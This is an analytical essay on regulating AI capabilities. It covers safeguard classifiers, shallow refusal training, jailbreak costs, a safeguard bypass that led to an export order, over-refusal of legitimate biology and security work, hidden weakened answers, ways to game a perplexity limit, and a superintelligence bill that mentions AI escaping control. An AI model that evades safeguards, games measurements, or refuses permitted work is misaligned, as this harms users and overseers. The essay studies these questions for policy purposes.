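A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks text for dangerous content. It can check a request before the model answers, or check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable Claude model, even though Fable 5 could have answered it.

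In account monitoring, the developer looks for patterns of misuse across stored conversations and can suspend a customer. Monitoring may reveal misuse that no single message shows, but often only after the model has given some help. The developer can also verify who its customers are and relax the filters for those it trusts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination defence in depth, because each layer is imperfect but together they make misuse very difficult. If refusal training failed on 5% of harmful requests and a classifier missed 2%, one harmful request in a thousand would get past both, provided the failures were independent. The true figure would probably be higher, because an unusual request may cause both layers to fail. The EU's examples of safeguards against fake intimate images use the same layers.

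### Why refusal is shallow

Refusal training changes surprisingly little of what a model writes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models that had received such training with versions that had not. For each position in an answer, it measured how far apart the two models' predictions of the next token were, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

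D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x after training, q(x) is the probability it gave before training, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If training changed nothing, D is zero. If a model's answers to a harmful request open with a refusal 2% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, D is about 3.5, treating all other openings as a single alternative. If training also changes the probability of some later word from 50% to 55%, D at that point is only about 0.005.

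The paper found that D was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so the training had mainly changed how answers begin. Even models without refusal training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers began their answers with a refusal phrase. A developer can therefore get good results on a refusal test by teaching a model little more than an opening phrase.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to language models generating each token to fit the ones before it. Once an answer has opened with an apology, the rest of the refusal follows almost automatically, so training has little left to correct in the later tokens.

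Research on models' internal workings supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that training after the initial stage changes how a model represents refusal but preserves how it represents knowledge. It also cites a study that traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. These findings are consistent with Ronchetti's experiment, in which an unlearning method made a model refuse hazardous requests but left it able to recognise nearly all the hazardous facts.

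Developers may be able to make refusals deeper. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and finds that this spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment. That should make the refusal harder to bypass. However, the knowledge would still be in the weights, because the method only teaches the model to decide better when to answer.

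### Fine-tuning and downloaded models

Refusal training changes a model only slightly, so it is easy to reverse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems, and the report covers models released up to October 2025.

The institute is more cautious about hosted models, saying that letting customers fine-tune them may add weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. A firm with no hostile intent might weaken a model's refusals as a side effect of fine-tuning it on thousands of its own invoices, which include no examples of refusing. The provider of a hosted model can still run classifiers on the fine-tuned version, inspect the training examples or withdraw the service.

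A downloaded model also comes without the classifiers and account monitoring, and its developer can't fix flawed refusals in copies people already have. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

A developer that offers the same model on its website and as a download therefore supplies two products with very different levels of protection. Under a conditional ban, an authority should assess the download without the website's classifiers. Of the measures discussed so far, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most likely to still offer some protection in the downloaded model.

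### How much harder safeguards have become to defeat

Evaluators often judge safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found one for every system it had tested, but the effort required had grown considerably. In tests involving biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes for one leading system to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

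The institute's testers were specialists, and it expects a novice to need far longer. It also cautions that getting an answer from a model does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. The comparison covers only two systems, and simple methods that anyone could find still got past the safeguards on other systems of the same period.

Protection also varies by subject. Davies reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains that companies build some monitors for one subject only, and that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying customers. Manipulation and rating people have many harmless uses, so progress on biological weapons does not show that filters for them would work as well.

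More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public competition, differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences, so a law could reasonably require robustness.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

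FAR.AI has since estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest subject. Buyers comparing these models on general ability would have no reason to expect such a difference.

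The security company Gray Swan publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a safeguard fails within one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical weapons in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon's. A patient person could easily make 50 attempts, so much depends on whether the provider notices the failed ones and closes the account.

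### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that classifiers trained to block help with weapons raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

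*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that uses less compute. A very small classifier monitors every exchange by reading activations that the main model already produces. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It also paid testers to attack the system.

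| Measure | Previous design | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0051 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Running cost (previous design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a vulnerability that produced answers to all eight questions.

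The clearest improvement is the lower cost. If the previous design cost about as much as Anthropic reported in 2025, the new one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, so a provider could hardly argue that such a filter is unaffordable. The gain in robustness is less certain, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

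The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when they measured a version of the older design themselves, its refusal rate was 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final system.

Anthropic's researchers also state that no defence is perfectly robust. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic is testing its own product here, but it reports such failures openly and gives more precise figures than most developers publish.

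### What legitimate users lose

Refusals fall unevenly across users because most people never ask about pathogens, so an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for some groups. If biology research made up 0.5% of traffic and all the refusals fell on it, one in ten of those requests would be refused.

Average benchmark scores can hide the effect of refusals in particular subjects, as they did for Fable 5. Anthropic set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin, and at launch they blocked almost all biology queries. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI scored the model twice, first letting a less capable model answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then counting refusals as failures. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score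 on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, taking Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced the number of biology requests diverted to another model by about 85%. Patients asking about their laboratory results and students learning biology should benefit most. The classifiers still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

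It is so cautious because Fable 5 could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and because harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For example, producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier given only a laboratory question cannot determine whether the work is for a vaccine or a weapon.

Researchers have complained about refusals where the danger is much less obvious. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several models in September about a method for removing human cells from patient samples, which makes the microbes in them easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, citing biosecurity. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The molecular biologist who had written the question scored Claude Opus 5's answer at 75% and those of two open-weight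 models at 85%.

One question, graded by one person, is weak evidence of the models' general quality. It does show that a refusal can have a downside without withholding the information. The researcher uses an open-weight model instead, and no provider monitors the conversation.

Security professionals have a similar problem. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers aim to block penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own systems, and bug bounty work, in which outsiders are rewarded for reporting flaws. Criminals use the same techniques, and legitimate work differs in who does it and with what authorisation. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it can better restrict access to known good actors. Its help page for Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 says that requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques still go to other models.

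Tightening a filter against one failure can also make it less useful to legitimate users. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The company said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A hidden limit is worse for a researcher than an open refusal, because a deliberately weakened answer may look like the best the model can do. Users can at least work around a refusal they can see. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on helping to develop advanced language models, and AI researchers objected strongly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, and that it warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

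### Reasonable, state of the art, incapable

No provider could use these safeguards to show that a model is incapable of giving dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute's tests and developers' own statements both count against such a claim. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. A prosecutor could quote that sentence as an admission under a capability ban, but it would do a provider little harm under a conditional ban, because the authority would ask how good the safeguards were and how quickly the provider repaired them.

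The 2026 measurements make that question easier to answer. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences that other leading developers already use. An authority applying a "state of the art" test could start with that standard. A provider whose safeguards can be broken for under $300 would struggle to call them state of the art when two competitors' safeguards withstand attacks costing many times more. The state of the art keeps changing, so the authority should compare products tested at about the same time.

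An authority also needs to decide which failures matter. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily they can obtain it. The total score places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from informational to critical. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

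The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that leads a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to decide which failures to fix first, but as a legal standard it would make a provider's safeguards look better whenever a competitor released an equally capable model without any.

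A law should also cover false refusals. If an authority penalises only harmful answers, the easiest way to comply is to make the model refuse nearly everything on the subject. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An authority could require providers to report how often their models do each, with separate figures for fields such as virology and security testing, where an average over all traffic would hide most of the harm from false refusals.

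## Limits on what the most advanced models may be able to do

A use ban relies on deterrence, which assumes that the authorities can find the offender and that the threat of punishment stops most people. Neither assumption is reliable for someone who wants to release an engineered virus, and if a very capable AI system escaped its developer's control, there might be no user to punish. These weaknesses are the best argument for limiting what models can do. Even a small probability matters when the harm is large enough. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year.

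Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a court cannot apply that definition until it is too late. It recommends banning risky precursors instead, as nuclear treaties do, and notes that product liability and export controls already attach liability to risky states of affairs without proof of intent. But a model's capabilities are harder to measure than enriched uranium, which an inspector can weigh, because the capabilities a test finds depend on how hard the tester tries. In 2026, American legislators, officials and companies each proposed or imposed limits of this kind, and each had to choose something to measure.

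### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. Its purpose is to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases.

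The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance and those that somebody could easily modify to do so.

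Both definitions are hard to apply. The first doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and the number of domains depends on how finely they are divided. Someone who lists forty branches of mathematics and one category for all manual trades will classify a system as superintelligent much sooner than someone who does the reverse. As noted in the lawyer's essay, nobody can safely test whether a system meets the second definition by being able to overthrow humanity.

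The bill therefore also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this provision already covers the models in use. That article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together describe five of the six characteristics, so readers can check most of Reason's claim.

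| Precursor trait | Do today's leading models have it? |
|---|---|
| "Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Probably |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, on the sponsors' own account |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably, for biological weapons at least |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, because nearly any chatbot can lie when told to |
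| Modifying its own functions | Depends on whether rewriting its own instructions or retraining a copy counts |

The first trait matters most, because AI that builds better AI is the usual explanation of how superintelligence might arrive. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors' own press release said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, which a prosecutor could cite as strong evidence of the offence.

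A court might narrow the list by counting a trait only if, in the model at issue, it "could lead to" superintelligence. A small chatbot on a student's laptop would then have no forbidden trait, because although it can lie, its lies could not lead to superintelligence. The bill's use of the word "displays" for these traits might also help a developer whose safeguards keep a dangerous ability from ever appearing. But the first trait is a "capacity", which a model has whether or not anyone prompts the model to use it. The charge is therefore convincing for the leading laboratories' models and much weaker for small ones.

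The sponsors may intend to stop the leading laboratories, since the same bill pauses advanced AI. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and a program that only reads X-rays would be unaffected. The pause ends when the new department has written its rules, but the ban on precursors has no such end date. If the traits mean what they appear to mean, the department would have few advanced general-purpose models left to approve. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a researcher who merely suspected that a model could speed up AI research would be taking a serious risk by keeping it.

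The bill has some unexpected supporters, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but Cappelletti gives it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances. That would be a real loss, but the objection doesn't address the view that the alternative is extinction. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' concern but declined to endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

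In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, a term the larger bill mentions once and never defines. Such a bill could drop the list of traits and regulate what laboratories do. It might, for example, forbid a company to let AI systems design and train their successors unless a person approves each stage. That would be a ban on a use by the developer itself, and an inspector could check compliance from the company's records without first deciding how capable the models were.

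### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While Sanders and Casar were still preparing their bill, the US government took two models off the market because of what they could do. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

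On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick cited this risk.

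The licence requirement extended beyond those countries to every foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, which in practice turned a restriction on who could have the models into a total ban.

For the first time, the department treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote access as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations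 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### What the government feared, and what changed

The capability at issue was finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than all but the most skilled human experts. The order came after the Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

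Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* on the day of the order. The company objected that the bypass was narrow and that other models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It also argued that recalling every model with a failure of this size would stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic's later tests support part of its objection, since every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

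Those tests show that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing special, but they don't settle whether the order was reasonable. The government was presumably worried about what else the same safeguards protected, since a bypass that does little damage can still reveal a weakness. But Anthropic could point to thousands of hours of testing in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That is better evidence of how well the safeguards protect more dangerous capabilities than one narrow bypass is.

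The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the reported bypass. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department, had examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

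Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model became less capable. The government stopped a capable product, then allowed it back once satisfied with the safeguards and, for Mythos 5, the customers. The order therefore worked as a conditional ban with no published condition. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains the reversal differently, arguing that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. This explanation fits the flaws in the Amazon report better than the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says no other model matched.

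Members of Congress criticised the procedure in a letter of 18 June, calling the order a significant new application of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed it, and said the rules did not require one to. He added that companies now know the government has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate with its voluntary early-access scheme.

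The best defence of this approach is its speed, since a letter took effect within hours and a statute on cyber capabilities might have taken years. But the letter was private, so other developers could not learn from it how capable a model is allowed to be or how strong its safeguards must be. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer. Anthropic also said it favoured a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

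### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more measurable approach. They want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

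Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An examiner gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p(xᵢ) it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ) )

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

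A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has several advantages for a regulator. The examiner needs no clever prompts, and a model can't refuse the test, because the examiner can read its probabilities directly from its calculations. The test is cheap, and the examiner can use unpublished text so that no one can train on it. Perplexity also falls smoothly as developers spend more on initial training, which would let them predict when a model will reach the limit.

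Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

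A developer could game a limit on perplexity by adding a few lines of code that halve every probability a model produces and spread the other half evenly over its whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A model with a perplexity of 2 would then score almost 4. Its first choice of token would stay the same, so it could answer every question exactly as well. An examiner with access to the code would soon notice this, but would find it harder to catch a developer who stopped the initial training just short of the limit and made up the difference with reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Tools and better prompting also add ability that perplexity doesn't measure.

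Perplexity also has no natural connection to human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. A limit on how far AI exceeds humans would therefore need another basis, such as a judgment that models with a certain perplexity have usually had certain skills. And a model may improve its perplexity by learning more about cooking or case law, neither of which is dangerous.

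Kaplan's objections are decisive against using perplexity as the only measure. They are less damaging if it is one of several, because results on another measure may expose a developer that games one. For example, a model with mediocre perplexity but outstanding results on cybersecurity tasks would obviously merit a closer look.

### Using capability to trigger duties

Existing laws mostly don't need such a precise line, because they use capability or computing power to decide who must take precautions, and they leave the model on the market.

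| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models with abilities that match the most advanced ones, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
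| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

For a typical language model, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. This gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for the Deep Ignorance models, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. That is less than a four-hundredth of the EU's threshold. A developer can estimate this number fairly easily before training starts, but can't know then what the finished model will be able to do.

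In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model presents systemic risks. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present them, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. Because the Act compares a model with the most advanced current ones, the legal standard rises as the field progresses, even if the threshold stays the same.

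California moved to this approach after a stricter bill failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) discusses SB 53 in the context of SB 1047, a vetoed bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Instead of SB 1047's "reasonably capable" test, SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish them in a framework and follow it. Prosecutors can then compare a company's conduct with its promises. But the company chooses what to promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

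Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but a trigger can tolerate more error than a ban. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer has to write some unnecessary reports. Under a ban, the same mistake would take a useful product away from everyone. The opposite error is more worrying, because the duties don't apply to a dangerous model below the line. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, just above the EU's threshold but far below California's. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would bring in more developers.

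### Regulating uses, models or companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development. Fraud is illegal whatever software the fraudster uses, and duties on developers weigh most heavily on start-ups, which can't afford large compliance departments. The firm invests in such start-ups, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is strong for the tenant-scoring agency and the funeral insurer, because the authorities can find both and both have something to lose. The best reply, which opened this section, is that a penalty does little to deter a person who intends mass murder, and no one can collect damages for a pandemic from an individual. Supporters of use bans can fairly ask for evidence that a model adds much to what such a person could already do, though there might be no conclusive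 evidence until an attack happens.

People who prefer to regulate models by capability can argue that this puts the duty on the developer, which is the source of the danger and the only organisation that can still change the product. They can also limit the duty to a few severe harms, which would exempt most developers. But a model is difficult to regulate because its abilities can grow after release, and because a company may use an unfinished model for its own research long before there is a product to test.

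In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on that second problem to propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, selected by a feature of the company such as its spending on AI research. A regulator could then examine how a company protects its weights, tests its systems and uses them internally, without deciding whether each new model is covered. Spending is also harder to disguise than a model's abilities, and a spending threshold would exempt small firms. The revenue condition in the California and New York laws is already a partial step in this direction.

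The best argument against an entity-based law is that dangerous capabilities do not stay inside large companies. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may cost a few hundred dollars, and a small laboratory may reach an ability a year or two after the leaders at a fraction of the cost. An entity-based law would not cover either case. It would be more useful while an ability is new and only a few companies have it, which is also when the least is known about the danger.

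Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that no one can judge whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people use it, though much of this debate assumes otherwise. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive business email may produce the same text whether the sender plans to add a brochure or a link to a fake bank, because the request need not mention the link that makes the email phishing. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters and browsers, and that testers should focus on finding out what attackers could gain.

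The case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives some support to critics of capability limits. The two products shared a model, and the government let approved organisations have the version with fewer safeguards before it let the public have the version with more. It evidently thought the danger depended on who was using the model.

Their argument, like the similar objection to SB 1047 from Wang, Barocas and colleagues, is weaker for dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Defences outside the model can still help, since companies that make DNA to order can screen orders. But these defences protect only against attacks that pass through such a checkpoint, and a model that its developer had lost control of might be able to attack without buying anything.

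## Use limits in supply contracts: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A supplier can ban certain uses of its AI model in a contract, for example through a usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with the model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article for government contractors, calls such policies common among AI vendors.

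In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two of these limits. The two limits prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare", or fully autonomous weapons. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have reached opposite conclusions about whether the department acted lawfully.

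### The disputed terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the department's usage policy was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but had always excluded the two disputed uses.

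For a long time the department did not treat these exclusions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

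"All lawful uses" is also a limit on use, but legislators set it and the government's own lawyers usually interpret it first. Suppose an analyst has lawfully obtained the location records and messages of 100,000 Americans and asks Claude for a profile of each. The department's clause would allow this, while Anthropic's would almost certainly forbid it. Anthropic worried about this gap because it believed AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address.

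### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

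The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and others soon began cutting off access.

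The formal designation, dated 3 March, was the first of its kind for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract wording and told him they were "very close".

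### Who should decide

Hegseth's main objection was that a supplier would hold a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's management. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that account is right, the government had good reason to object, because an officer responding to an attack cannot wait for a company to grant an exception.

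Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier if Claude did not suit its needs. In defending the limit on autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that Claude, which it had trained and tested, was not reliable enough for such warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. An aircraft manufacturer makes a similar judgment when it refuses to approve loads it has not tested, and it is usually better placed than the buyer to make it.

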